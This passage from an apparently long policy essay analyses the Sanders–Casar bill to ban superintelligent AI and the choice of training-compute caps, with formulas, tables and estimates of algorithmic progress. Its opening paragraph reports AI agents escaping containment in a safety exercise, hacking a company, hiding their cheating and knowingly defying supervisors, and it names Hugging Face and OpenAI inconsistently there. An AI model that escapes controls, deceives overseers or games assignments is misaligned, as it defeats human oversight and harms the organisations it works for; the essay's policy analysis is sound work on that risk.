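The precursor clause covers more. When Sanders announced the bill, he referred to an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), over a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked the company to find answers to their assignment. They also tried to hide their cheating and acknowledged to one another that they were violating their supervisors' instructions. The bill's list of traits includes both hacking past restrictions and deceiving humans. An inspector could not have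 predicted this behavior from the agents' training compute.

Schlangen argues in Reason that the bill would therefore outlaw AI that the leading companies develop today. Part of the evidence is the sponsors' press release, which described current models as able to "circumvent restrictions to hack into computers" and to "automate research to build smarter AI". These abilities closely match two of the listed traits.

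Schlangen's argument is stronger for hacking than for research. On research, the article cites an estimate by Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), a nonprofit that tests AI systems, that Anthropic's models were getting better at clearly defined tasks roughly twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025. METR attributed most of the speedup to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research. Schlangen accepts that people could argue over whether a doubling "greatly" accelerates research, but points out that "automate" has no such qualifier. However, the trait is the capacity to automate "the process" of research. A court might read this as the whole process, in which case a model that does much of the work under human direction wouldn't qualify.

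Schlangen also objects that the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. A company that had already found hacking or deception in one model would struggle to claim that it saw no risk of them in the next.

Casar has answered a related criticism by saying that the bill would not pause all AI systems, and he spoke hopefully of "medical breakthroughs", Roll Call reports. This defends the pause, since a medical model below 10^25 FLOP could go ahead. It doesn't answer Schlangen's objection, because the ban on precursors has no compute minimum. A small model for designing drugs might also help someone design a biological weapon, and that ability is one of the forbidden traits.

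In November, on the podcast *Machine Gods*, Casar called for a narrower "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that repeatedly designs and builds better AI, and suggested that some Republicans might support it. Asked how such a ban would work, Casar pointed to the existing bill. Schlangen replies that the existing bill uses the term "recursive self-improvement" only once and doesn't define it.

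The sponsors may well want to reach current systems. Sanders told reporters that if the industry's leaders admit they are losing control, it is irresponsible to let them make their products more advanced. In their summary, Sanders and Casar also give the new department two separate jobs, supervising the destruction of any superintelligence and supervising the removal of dangerous capabilities such as subverting shutdown commands. The second job implies that a company could repair a model with a forbidden trait and keep it. That would seem unlawful if merely possessing the model were an offense, unless the department's supervision counted as permission.

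### Opposition and an alternative wording

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI industry, opposed the proposal in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026) on the day it was announced, before the sponsors had released the full text. He supports a federal AI agency and thinks a temporary pause, even one lasting years, may be necessary. But he considers a permanent, unilateral ban on research into superhuman AI too broad and expects it to leave the United States behind. He also thinks the proposal focuses too much on hypothetical risks at the expense of current ones.

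Sanders and Casar have a partial reply to the charge of acting alone. Their bill would require the new department to work with the State Department toward international agreements banning superintelligence, and Sanders urged President Trump to negotiate limits with China's president, Xi Jinping. Trump had told the United Nations General Assembly that week that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that there is also a bill in Britain. But neither country's law would stop a Chinese company from training a model in China.

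People who worry about advanced AI disagree about the bill. Several employees of leading AI companies endorsed it, including Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI. Brendan Steinhauser, head of the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but called for "a more measured approach". Cappelletti thinks the bill is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress.

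Marcus also calls the proposal naive about the complexities of benchmarking (using standard tests to compare AI systems) and warns that authoritarians could "play games with the rules". A law that defines superintelligence by comparing AI with people needs a list of tasks, and whoever writes the list has a lot of control over the result. Officials could choose tasks that kept a favored company's model legal or got a rival's banned.

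As an alternative, Marcus recommends language from Aguirre that mentions neither superintelligence nor FLOP. Developers could keep building narrow tools, along with systems they can reasonably expect to be well below the current frontier in software development, cyber capabilities and autonomy. Before building systems with more combined intelligence, generality and autonomy, they would have to show a capable independent authority, "with high assurance", that alignment, control and oversight were sufficient. Marcus likes the incentive this creates, since companies would have a standard to meet instead of a ban that only Congress could undo.

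Aguirre's wording also puts the burden of proof on the developer. A company couldn't defend a dangerous model by pointing out that its training compute was below a limit. But a comparison with the frontier still requires benchmarks, so Marcus's own objection applies here too. The developer also has to form a reasonable expectation before the model exists, when planned compute is among the few things anyone can measure. A regulator applying this standard would therefore probably still ask for the FLOP figure.

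## Choosing the first limit

Anyone who drafts a compute cap has to choose a number without knowing how much compute it takes to train a superintelligence, because nobody has built one. Some guesses are very low. *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023) gives a 75 percent chance that one high-end gaming PC of that year could run a human-level AI at human speed, though this isn't a direct estimate of training compute. A reader who commented on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's explanation of its compute limits thought that 10^20 FLOP might be enough to train a superintelligence. One H100 could perform that many operations in about 27 hours. The reader added that such a limit would be very impractical to enforce, so a plan shouldn't depend on enforcing it.

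Scaling laws can't determine the first limit, because they predict a model's error on text and not its abilities. A forecaster would have to connect the two. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* mentions one way to try, estimating how much compute a model needs to write text indistinguishable from a person's. MIRI thinks the laws might support solid predictions if a halt had stopped progress in algorithms and data, but the first limit would already be in force by then.

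### MIRI's case for 10^24

MIRI says it wants the world to have the most advanced AI it can without substantially increasing catastrophic risk. A cap that is too low would waste much of AI's value, while one that is too high could be disastrous. MIRI compares the situation to driving through fog toward a cliff at an unknown distance, where "the correct decision is to slam on the brakes". The comparison works only for someone who already believes there is a cliff, in which case uncertainty about its distance is a reason to choose a low cap.

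MIRI also thinks the cliff may be close. AI companies had begun to say they couldn't rule out their models giving novices substantial help with biological and chemical weapons, and there were anecdotal reports of AI speeding up AI development inside the companies. OpenAI had announced plans for a "true automated AI researcher by March of 2028". MIRI worries about automated AI research in particular because, if the ability to do it spread widely, inspectors would find it harder to verify restrictions on research.

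MIRI imagines that its treaty would take effect one to two years after publication, and algorithms would improve in the meantime. It cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls by about a factor of three each year, and says newer data suggest a much faster fall. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP under the treaty would therefore be more capable than one trained with the same compute when MIRI chose that number.

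MIRI gives no formula, but the argument about delay implies one:

C = E / g^t

The first limit can be calculated as C = E / g^t, where C is the cap, E is the largest amount of training compute that experience has shown to be tolerable, g is the yearly improvement in algorithms, and t is the number of years before the cap takes effect. If E is 10^25 FLOP, g is 3 and t is 2, the cap is about 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP, close to MIRI's figure. If g is 10 instead, the cap is 10^23 FLOP. A drafter who thought experience had shown 5 × 10^26 FLOP to be tolerable would get a cap of about 5.6 × 10^25 FLOP with g at 3. The result depends heavily on E, and people who disagree about how dangerous current models are will disagree about E.

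A higher cap would be easier to monitor. MIRI notes that 100,000 chips working on a 10^26 FLOP run are much more noticeable than 1,000 chips working on a 10^24 FLOP run, but it gave this little weight. Sixteen H100s, the largest cluster the treaty leaves unmonitored, would take 730 days to reach the 10^24 FLOP cap, longer than any training run so far. They would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP, the point at which developers must seek approval. MIRI set that lower limit high enough that hobbyists wouldn't cross it by accident.

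MIRI acknowledges it would be betting that nobody can train a superintelligence with 10^24 FLOP using the algorithms and data that exist when the treaty begins, and that illicit research after that date won't make 10^22 FLOP enough. None of these considerations favors 10^24 over, say, 3 × 10^23, and MIRI calls its thresholds a current best guess that negotiators could change.

### The limits and the models of 2025 and 2026

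Scher and colleagues calculate training costs from October 2025 rental prices for NVIDIA's B200 chips, assuming the chips run at half their peak speed with 8-bit numbers. On that basis, a run at MIRI's cap would cost about a million dollars. At the same prices, a run at Aguirre's cap of 10^27 would cost about a billion.

Most estimates for larger models come from Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that tracks AI development. The table lists some of them alongside the two caps.

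| Model | Estimated training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of MIRI's cap | Share of Aguirre's cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4 × 10^24 | 4 | 0.4% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 5 × 10^24 | 5 | 0.5% |
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 21 | 2% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 38 | 4% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.5 × 10^26 (speculative) | 150 | 15% |
| Grok-3 | 4.6 × 10^26 | 460 | 46% |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10^26 | 500 | 50% |

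xAI's Grok 4, released in 2025, still has the largest training run in Epoch AI's 2026 summary, probably more because of secrecy than because of a slowdown. In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that training compute for frontier language models was growing fivefold a year, or doubling every 5.2 months. On that trend, a training run would have passed 10^27 FLOP about five months after Grok 4 and reached 2.5 × 10^27 after a year. The largest models of 2026 may therefore exceed both caps, but their developers haven't published the figures that would confirm it.

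Outside estimates of training compute can be badly wrong. When a developer gives too few details, Epoch AI infers the compute from the model's test scores. On models with known compute, this method was off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For GPT-4.5, Epoch gives a low-precision figure of 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, while a 2026 study discussed below uses about 4 × 10^27, about sixty times as much. Depending on the estimate, GPT-4.5 used either far less compute than Aguirre's cap allows or four times as much.

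### Aguirre's case for 10^27

In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre separates what governments must prevent from what they must manage. He puts runaway progress to superintelligence in the first group, where he wants limits that are hard and as unambiguous as possible. The only known way to make powerful, general AI is to train neural networks with enormous amounts of computation, and a handful of companies control the supply of the necessary chips. Aguirre concludes that limits on compute and running speed can "likely" prevent runaway superintelligence, even if they let some dangerous systems through.

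The essay calls total computation a "very imperfect" proxy for capability. The only reason it gives for its number is that no existing system had used that much computation, and a footnote says a larger or smaller number might be justified as people learn how capability scales with compute. Aguirre and MIRI thus both use existing models as their reference point.

A hypothetical example shows how much risk a cap of 10^27 FLOP could leave to Aguirre's licensing and liability rules. Suppose someone believes that the compute needed for superintelligence is between 10^24 and 10^34 FLOP and is equally likely to fall in any tenfold range between them. For that person, the chance that 10^27 FLOP is enough should be 30 percent. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, that chance would rise to about 40 percent after two years. Under a cap of 10^24 FLOP, it would rise from zero to about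 10 percent. These are the odds that a developer could train a superintelligence within the cap, and the odds that anyone would do so are lower. Still, someone who accepts MIRI's view of the stakes would find a 30 percent chance intolerable.

The cap Aguirre proposes in *Keep the Future Human* also left little room above the largest models from the start. It is only about twice the estimated training compute of Grok-3, which came out in February 2025. If training compute has followed Epoch AI's trend since then, the cap would now stop the largest training runs, even though it was meant to allow them.

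Al Ramiah and colleagues don't specify a threshold in their Pause Button paper. They argue that capability tests can't serve as the trigger for a pause, because testers can look only for failures they have already thought of. Aviation regulators can estimate risk from a long record of accidents, but AI has no comparable record. Al Ramiah and colleagues would use tests only to adjust the threshold later, so a regulator who followed their advice would still need another basis for the first limit.

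### How well compute predicts capability

These arguments all depend on the assumption that models trained with more compute are generally more capable. Two papers from 2024 set out the early dispute, which was about thresholds that trigger scrutiny, not about bans.

*On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) argues that no government has justified choosing 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP over some other figure. Researchers have a poor record of predicting which abilities appear at which scale, so nobody can tell whether a threshold is in the right place. Hooker also lists small models that beat much larger ones. Aya 23 8B easily outperforms BLOOM 176B despite having only 4.5 percent as many parameters, and Llama-3 8B easily outperforms Falcon 180B. On a public leaderboard, a growing number of models with more than 13 billion parameters scored below the best model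 under that size. Better data and training methods explain much of this. Hooker recommends a threshold that adjusts automatically to a percentile of each year's models, combined with other measures in a risk index.

Hooker's examples show that size is a poor guide to capability across generations of models. They are weaker evidence about compute because they compare parameter counts, and training compute also depends on the amount of data. A small model trained on a lot of text can use more compute than its size suggests.

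Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker raises relevant problems but lacks nuance about what thresholds are for. They accept that risk estimates, capability tests and effective compute (training compute adjusted for better algorithms) would track risk more closely than training compute does. But regulators can't measure these as easily or as early, and a first filter needs to be easy to measure early on. They also point out that a developer who cuts training compute to avoid a threshold will generally get a weaker model.

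Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, tested the relationship with 38 language models. They fitted curves to older models, predicted the scores of newer ones on six benchmarks, and compared the predictions with the actual results. They made some predictions directly from training compute or release date. For others, they first estimated a general measure of ability, either a rating based on users' preferences between pairs of answers or a single score combining several benchmarks. The table gives the typical error for frontier models, in percentage points.

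| Method | Predicting from compute | Predicting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| Straight to the benchmark score | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Through user ratings | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Through the combined score | 10.5 | 8.2 |

Among frontier models, both compute and release date had a nearly straight-line relationship with the two general measures, and each fit explained more than 91 percent of the variation. The most accurate forecasts used release date, which is a proxy for both bigger training runs and better algorithms, while compute reflects only the bigger training runs. The results rest on few frontier models, and the compute figures leave out post-training. Pimpale and colleagues had to use dates for their own forecasts of later models because most leading developers no longer disclosed training compute.

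Erben and colleagues show a clear relationship between compute and error on text across 231 language models, but they think the link between pre-training compute and capability has weakened as developers rely more on other methods. Researchers once needed models of about 34 billion parameters to score 80 percent on a standard test of school mathematics, but a model of only 125 million parameters reached 63 percent with specialized training data. Such small models seem to lack the flexibility to reason across many subjects. A compute cap may therefore work better against a general superintelligence than against a system with a single dangerous skill.

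In the largest study so far, *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026), Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson analyzed 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They used a statistical model to estimate how much training compute, release period, developer and everything else each contributed to differences in scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. Compute explained only 32 percent of the variation across all the models, but it accounted for 80 to 90 percent of the best-scoring models' performance.

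The two results are consistent because compute at the frontier grew about 5,000-fold in the sample, which outweighed other differences between models. Those differences matter a great deal among models with similar compute. After allowing for developer and release date, Mertens and colleagues found that a model at the 10th percentile of efficiency would need 41 times as much compute to match the performance of one at the 90th percentile. On a mathematics test, the factor was 186.

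This is a problem for a cap, because if every leading developer trains just below the same limit, their models will differ only in ways that compute doesn't explain. A 41-fold spread around 10^24 FLOP is wider than the gap in training compute between MIRI's cap and Llama 3.1 405B.

The frontier result also depends partly on the disputed figure for GPT-4.5. Mertens and colleagues took estimates for large proprietary models from the website LifeArchitect.ai, which they acknowledge are very uncertain. On the study's logarithmic scale, the top score rose by 2.5 points between Llama 2 70B and GPT-4.5. Extra compute contributed 2.9 points, which other factors partly offset. Using Epoch AI's figure without changing the rest of the equation would cut compute's contribution to about 1.5 points. Compute would still be the largest factor, as it was when Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without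 the website's estimates. They left out reasoning models, and when they added ten, frontier progress depended less on scale.

Grok 4 is another reason not to infer capability from FLOP. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, xAI pre-trained it on more data than any earlier model, but assessments didn't find it markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4. Epoch AI speculatively estimates that Opus 4 took less than a third as much compute as Grok 4.

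Researchers disagree about compute thresholds. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) finds that some experts favor well-designed thresholds, some oppose them, and others would use them only alongside closer measures of risk. The studies above support the general claim that a large cut in compute makes models weaker, but none of them measured anything like the ability to destroy humanity, so they can't show that any particular limit is low enough.

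### Thresholds in existing law

Lawmakers have already written compute thresholds into several measures, though crossing them brings extra duties and doesn't make training illegal.

| Measure | Threshold | Consequence of crossing it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | Developer must notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce risks, report serious incidents and secure the model | In force |
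| US Executive Order 14110 (2023) | 10^26 operations | Developer must report safety tests and security measures | Rescinded |
| California SB 53 (2025) | 10^26 operations, including fine-tuning | Model counts as a "frontier model", with transparency duties for its developer | In force |
| S. 2938, Hawley's bill (2025) | More than 10^26 operations | Developer must join a federal testing program before deployment | In committee |

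*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes 10^26 FLOP as the emerging standard for additional scrutiny. Hawley's bill comes closest to addressing a ban. According to LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, its testing program would have to assess the prospect of superintelligence. The bill defines this as AI that can work autonomously for long periods, match or exceed human cognitive performance across most domains, and potentially modify itself to escape human control. The government would also have to develop options, including nationalization, for extreme cases. But the bill would not limit the size of training runs.

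The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Erben and colleagues think lawmakers probably chose the number to cover the leading models of the time. They recommend raising it to 10^26, because the lower threshold now covers older models that probably don't pose systemic risks, and regulators have limited staff. They would like regulators to focus on the 10 to 20 most advanced models. Epoch AI has identified 33 models at or above 10^25 FLOP and another 22 that might be. It projects about 30 models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, so even the higher threshold would soon cover more models than Erben and colleagues want.

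A ban needs a compute threshold tied to danger, and that threshold falls as algorithms improve. A threshold that selects the leading models tends to rise with the frontier, so the statutory figures are poor evidence of where a ban should begin. One commenter on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's post suggested that political feasibility had determined the statutory figures more than safety analysis had, and a member of the institute's team partly agreed. The same commenter warned that people might dismiss 10^24 as outside the range of acceptable policy because it is a tenth of the EU figure and a hundredth of California's.

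Government advisers have been wary of relying on compute even for rules less strict than a ban. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) says that lawmakers shouldn't use training compute alone, partly because it doesn't reflect how companies distribute a model or how people use it. *Beyond Training* (2026) likewise treats thresholds as useful for identifying models at the training stage, but not as a system for governing them afterward. In Europe, the 10^25 figure triggers reporting and testing, while the Sanders–Casar bill would use the same figure to trigger a much heavier consequence, a halt to development.

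### Harmless models above the cap

Developers have already trained many models with more than 10^24 FLOP without catastrophe, which is the obvious objection to a cap at that level. MIRI acknowledged that the frontier systems of the time weren't yet dangerous in the relevant sense, although they might be close to some dangerous capabilities.

MIRI's first answer is that the treaty leaves existing models in use, so people would lose only new and better ones. That loss could still be large. Erben and colleagues estimate that post-training took about a fifth of DeepSeek-R1's compute. If so, it used roughly 8 × 10^23 FLOP, eight times the treaty's limit on post-training. Under that limit, a developer could keep an older model reasonably current but couldn't repeat the work that turned DeepSeek's base model into a reasoning model.

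MIRI also distinguishes its purpose from that of people who want to hold AI at its present level. Someone worried about jobs might want a low cap for its own sake, since even modest improvements could put people out of work. MIRI would accept models better than today's if it knew how much better they could safely be. It expects the dangerous level to be above the existing frontier but doesn't know how far above, so it would keep new training below the frontier as a precaution.

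A critic can answer that each uneventful increase in scale is evidence that the next one will be safe too, and that Grok 4 used about 500 times the compute MIRI would allow. This evidence is limited because it comes from models trained with the algorithms available at the time. A developer who repeated Grok 4's training run with later methods would get a more capable system. Past increases are also weak evidence about capabilities that appear suddenly, which Hooker, who opposes compute thresholds, argues researchers are bad at predicting.

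## Lowering the limit as algorithms improve

A fixed compute cap becomes less strict every year, because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. Miotti's 2023 treaty, MIRI's treaty and *Keep the Future Human* all let officials lower the cap in response, but none of them sets a rate or a formula. Choosing the rate is much harder than writing the formula, because published estimates of yearly improvement range from about twofold to sixtyfold.

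### A formula for the falling cap

Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, relative to a base year. If efficiency grows by a factor g each year, a run of C FLOP that takes place t years after the base year has an effective compute of C × g^t. A cap that starts at C0 holds effective compute constant only if it follows

C(t) = C0 / g^t

Suppose MIRI's cap of 10^24 FLOP stays fixed for three years while algorithms become g times more efficient each year. If g is 3, developers could then train models as capable as those that needed 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP at the start. If g is 10, the figure is 10^27 FLOP, so MIRI's cap would allow models as capable as those Aguirre's cap allowed at the start.

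*From AGI to ASI* (2026) treats growth in effective compute as the product of three trends: more computation per dollar, larger spending on hardware, and better algorithms. Computation per dollar has grown by about 1.5 times a year for six decades, and a conservative estimate for all three trends combined is tenfold growth a year. A fixed cap prevents the first two trends from enlarging a training run, but it doesn't stop better algorithms from increasing the run's effective compute.

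A cap that falls by a factor of g each year takes log(C0 / C1) / log(g) years to go from C0 to a lower level C1. The table shows this time for several values of g.

| Yearly improvement (g) | Time for the required compute to halve | Cap falls from 10^27 to 10^24 | Cap falls from 10^24 to 10^22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 months | 10 years | 6.6 years |
| 3 | 7.6 months | 6.3 years | 4.2 years |
| 10 | 3.6 months | 3 years | 2 years |
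| 20 | 2.8 months | 2.3 years | 1.5 years |
| 60 | 2 months | 1.7 years | 1.1 years |

At g = 3, Aguirre's cap would fall below the estimated training compute of Grok 4 within eight months, and would then prohibit training runs of a size that companies had already carried out.

At the same rate, MIRI's cap would fall a hundredfold in 4.2 years, to 10^22 FLOP, the level at which its treaty now begins monitoring. The monitoring threshold would have to fall as well. Scher and colleagues note that the cluster size inspectors must monitor would also shrink threefold each year. It would fall from 16 H100s to fewer than two after two years, and eventually inspectors couldn't enforce the limit. The treaty's restrictions on research are meant to bring g, the factor by which algorithms improve each year, close to 1. At g = 1.2, the same reduction in the cap would take 25 years.

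### The lag between reviews

The formula describes a cap that falls continuously, but officials meet at intervals. If they reset the cap every T years, the effective compute it permits reaches g^T times the intended level just before each reset. With resets every two years, that is 9 times the intended level if g = 3 and 100 times if g = 10.

The yearly reviews in Miotti's treaty would limit the excess to threefold at g = 3 and tenfold at g = 10. MIRI's treaty schedules a review conference every three years, but its technical body can propose new thresholds at any time. If nobody changed the cap between conferences, the excess could reach 27-fold at g = 3 and a thousandfold at g = 10. To keep the excess below twofold, officials would have to reset the cap every seven or eight months at g = 3, and about every three and a half months at g = 10.

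The drafters could avoid the excess altogether by setting each new cap at the level it should reach by the end of the period. The cap would then be too strict at first. With two-year reviews at g = 3, developers would start each period with a ninth of the compute the drafters meant to allow.

Frequent cuts are also difficult to apply to training runs that last for months. At g = 10, the cap falls by more than two-thirds in six months, so a six-month run that was just within the cap when it began would use more than three times the cap in force when it ended. The law therefore has to specify whether the cap is set by the run's start date or a later one. The start date is the practical choice, since a developer can't plan a run around a cap that will change halfway through. But this would encourage developers to begin their largest runs just before a cut.

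### Estimates of the yearly improvement

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, produced the threefold figure that MIRI's treaty cites. They gathered results for 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, which other researchers or they themselves had tested on standard collections of text. They then fitted a scaling law in which parameters and data become more effective each year:

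L = A / (N × e^(at))^α + B / (D × e^(bt))^β

Here L is the model's error in predicting text, N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of training data and t is the time in years. The other letters are constants that the fit determines. Two of them, a and b, are the yearly growth rates in how efficiently models use parameters and data. Because training compute is about 6 × N × D, these two rates add together to give g = e^(a + b).

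Ho and colleagues found that the compute needed to reach a given error halved every 8.4 months, which makes g about 2.7. Their 95 percent confidence interval is 4.5 to 14.3 months, which corresponds to a g of 6.3 to 1.8. The estimate covers only pre-training and can't separate better algorithms from better data. The trend implies a 22,000-fold gain over nine years, but they found no gain as large as 10,000-fold between actual models in their data.

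Other figures are close to this one. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) compares it with a guess of about fourfold a year by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and an estimate of about threefold based on the falling price of using AI models. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports that the compute needed for a fixed score in image recognition halved every nine months, a gain of about 2.5-fold a year. The agreement is weaker support than it seems, because some figures are for training language models, some for running them, and some for training image-recognition models.

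Aaron Scher, the first-named author of MIRI's treaty, reached a much higher figure in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (MIRI, 2025). Scher compared models from 2023 to 2025 by their scores on an index that averages ten benchmarks. For each of several score levels, Scher fitted a line through the models that had reached it with less training compute than any before them, and measured how fast the required compute fell. The weighted average across these lines was about sixtyfold a year, and the median was sixteenfold. After considering other evidence, Scher settled on twentyfold.

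Two Chinese models illustrate the trend. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B. It was more capable, and its developers used about a tenth as much training compute. But it wrote much longer answers, so some of the saving in training depended on using more computation to run the model.

Scher's estimate of how fast the required compute fell varies widely with the score chosen, from twofold a year for a score of 50 to 30,000-fold a year for a score of 45. The steeper rate doesn't reflect a major discovery. Grok-3 was the first model in the data to reach 45, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet matched it about a week later with far less compute. A commenter on the post argued that the method overstates progress, partly because developers increasingly tune their models to benchmarks. Scher replied that removing the most suspicious models barely changed the result.

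The critic agreed that threefold was too low. Scher and the critic then forecast how much compute developers would need to match DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp's score a year after its release. Training that model took an estimated 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP, almost four times what MIRI's cap would allow. Scher expected developers to need a twentieth of that compute, which is about a fifth of the cap, and the critic expected them to need about a thirteenth.

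Anson Ho, first author of the 2024 study, has also moved to a higher figure. Ho's best guess in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) is tenfold a year, including post-training. Ho calls the evidence "pretty shoddy" and accepts the serious criticism that the 2024 paper assumed all developers had equally good methods at any given time. Without that assumption, the growth rate could be as much as nine times slower. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by Ho and colleagues, used a combined capability score instead of error on text and estimated sixfold a year. Scher objects that a crucial step in that calculation relied on only 12 models from one developer's product line.

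The next table shows how each estimate would affect MIRI's cap. It includes an estimate by Mertens and colleagues that improvements available to all developers raised efficiency 7.5-fold between October 2022 and March 2025, or about 2.3-fold a year.

| Estimate | What it measures | Yearly factor | A cap of 10^24 after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mertens and colleagues | Shared gains on a test of knowledge and reasoning | 2.3 | 1.9 × 10^23 |
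| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Error on text, pre-training only | 2.7 (1.8 to 6.3) | 1.4 × 10^23 |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | Combined capability score | 6 (2 to 50) | 2.8 × 10^22 |
| Epoch AI article | Best guess, including post-training | 10 (2 to 50) | 10^22 |
| Scher | Catching up with earlier models | 20 (2 to 200) | 2.5 × 10^21 |

The highest and lowest results differ by a factor of about 75 after two years. Part of the disagreement is about what to measure. Scher distinguishes catch-up progress from progress at the frontier. Catch-up progress reduces the compute needed to match a capability that some model already has, while frontier progress determines how far better methods can extend the most advanced capabilities. Catch-up can be faster because developers can train a small model on the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example in Epoch AI's article, kept 97 percent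 of the larger model's capabilities with about 3 percent of its training compute.

For a ban on superintelligence, the frontier rate matters more than the catch-up rate. Ho's article points out that if nobody has trained a model with more than 10^25 FLOP, copying from existing models lets developers reproduce their abilities with less compute but not exceed them. Under MIRI's cap, developers could use today's models to teach smaller ones, but they would have no new, larger models to learn from. A drafter who also wants to keep an existing ability, such as help with biological weapons, away from small developers should use the catch-up rate, which is faster.

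### Gains that depend on scale

Using a single value of g also means assuming that a better method saves the same proportion of compute in small and large training runs. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested this by trying to account for the 22,000-fold gain. They took a small transformer, the type of network behind current language models, and replaced its newer components with older ones. After each replacement, they measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same error.

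Most of the changes that Gundlach and colleagues tested improved efficiency by less than a factor of two. Together, the changes made the transformer 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, the older kind of network it replaced. Multiplying the separate gains would have predicted a factor of 21.7. Even with generous allowances for innovations they didn't test, the researchers could explain a gain of less than a hundredfold at small scale.

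The transformer's advantage grew with the size of the training run, rising from 7.9-fold to 29-fold as Gundlach and colleagues trained both kinds of network to a lower error. They extended the trend to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a typical scale for notable models in 2023, and estimated a total gain of 3,360-fold since 2012, or about 2.1-fold a year. The switch to transformers and a better rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more data together accounted for 88 percent of that gain on a logarithmic scale. At 10^16 FLOP, the total gain might be only 20-fold.

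This is a long extrapolation, because the largest network trained had 29 million parameters. Scale also can't explain all the improvement. Epoch AI's article notes that models kept improving over the previous year without much growth in training compute, and suggests that better data is the likelier cause.

If Gundlach and colleagues are right that the gain from a new method depends on the amount of compute used, the falling-cap formula needs a correction. They write the gain as f(C), meaning that C / f(C) operations with the new method achieve what C operations achieved with the old one. A cap that starts at C0 must then fall to C0 / f(C0). If a method saved a factor of ten at 10^27 FLOP but only a factor of two at 10^24, Aguirre's cap would have to drop from 10^27 to 10^26 FLOP, and MIRI's from 10^24 to 5 × 10^23.

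A low cap might also slow the discovery of new methods. Some of the measured progress came from using the same few innovations in ever larger training runs, and that part would end when the runs stopped growing. Gundlach and colleagues add that a method whose benefits appear only at scale may look modest in small experiments. Researchers who can't run large experiments might never recognize its value.

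MIRI's cap is nearly 80 times the scale at which Gundlach and colleagues calculated the 3,360-fold gain, so it isn't low enough to take away the gains developers already have. Researchers would also adapt to a lasting limit. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests they might design algorithms to make better use of small training runs, as university laboratories already do to some extent. Past progress at small scale could then be a poor guide to future progress, because the best-funded researchers weren't concentrating on small runs. However, the paper also describes an extreme case in which better algorithms stop helping once developers lack the compute to exploit them.

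### Sudden jumps

Algorithms don't improve by the same amount each year. Ho and colleagues credit the introduction of the transformer in 2017 with a 7.2-fold reduction in compute, with a wide interval of 3.3 to 45.7. At an average rate of threefold a year, that is about 1.8 years of progress at once. They estimate a 6.6-fold reduction for a run of 10^22 FLOP, so a low cap would have offered little protection against this jump. Gundlach and colleagues put the transformer's advantage over the LSTM at about 77-fold at 2017 compute levels, or nearly four years of progress at the same rate. Reasoning models brought another jump, roughly tenfold on some benchmarks according to Epoch AI's article.

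If algorithms suddenly became 7.2 times more efficient under MIRI's treaty, the cap would have to fall at once from 10^24 to 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP. Scher and colleagues think such jumps could be especially dangerous because they might come with little warning. Steady progress would give governments time to see that the agreement was becoming unstable.

Under their treaty's emergency procedure, the head of the technical body can lower the thresholds immediately if waiting would create a security risk. The change lasts thirty days and then needs approval from the Executive Council. Thirty days is short enough for the procedure to be useful at any of the estimated rates of algorithmic progress, but officials can't use it until they learn about the discovery.

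The treaty's approved list of methods gives some protection in the meantime, because developers can't legally use a new discovery in a run above 10^22 FLOP until the technical body has accepted it. Nobody checks runs below that level, but a new method would have to cut the compute needed by a factor of a hundred before an unmonitored run could match one at the cap. The transformer alone wouldn't have done that, by either estimate, but ordinary progress would in 4.2 years at g = 3 and in two years at g = 10.

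### Schedules, indexes and individual decisions

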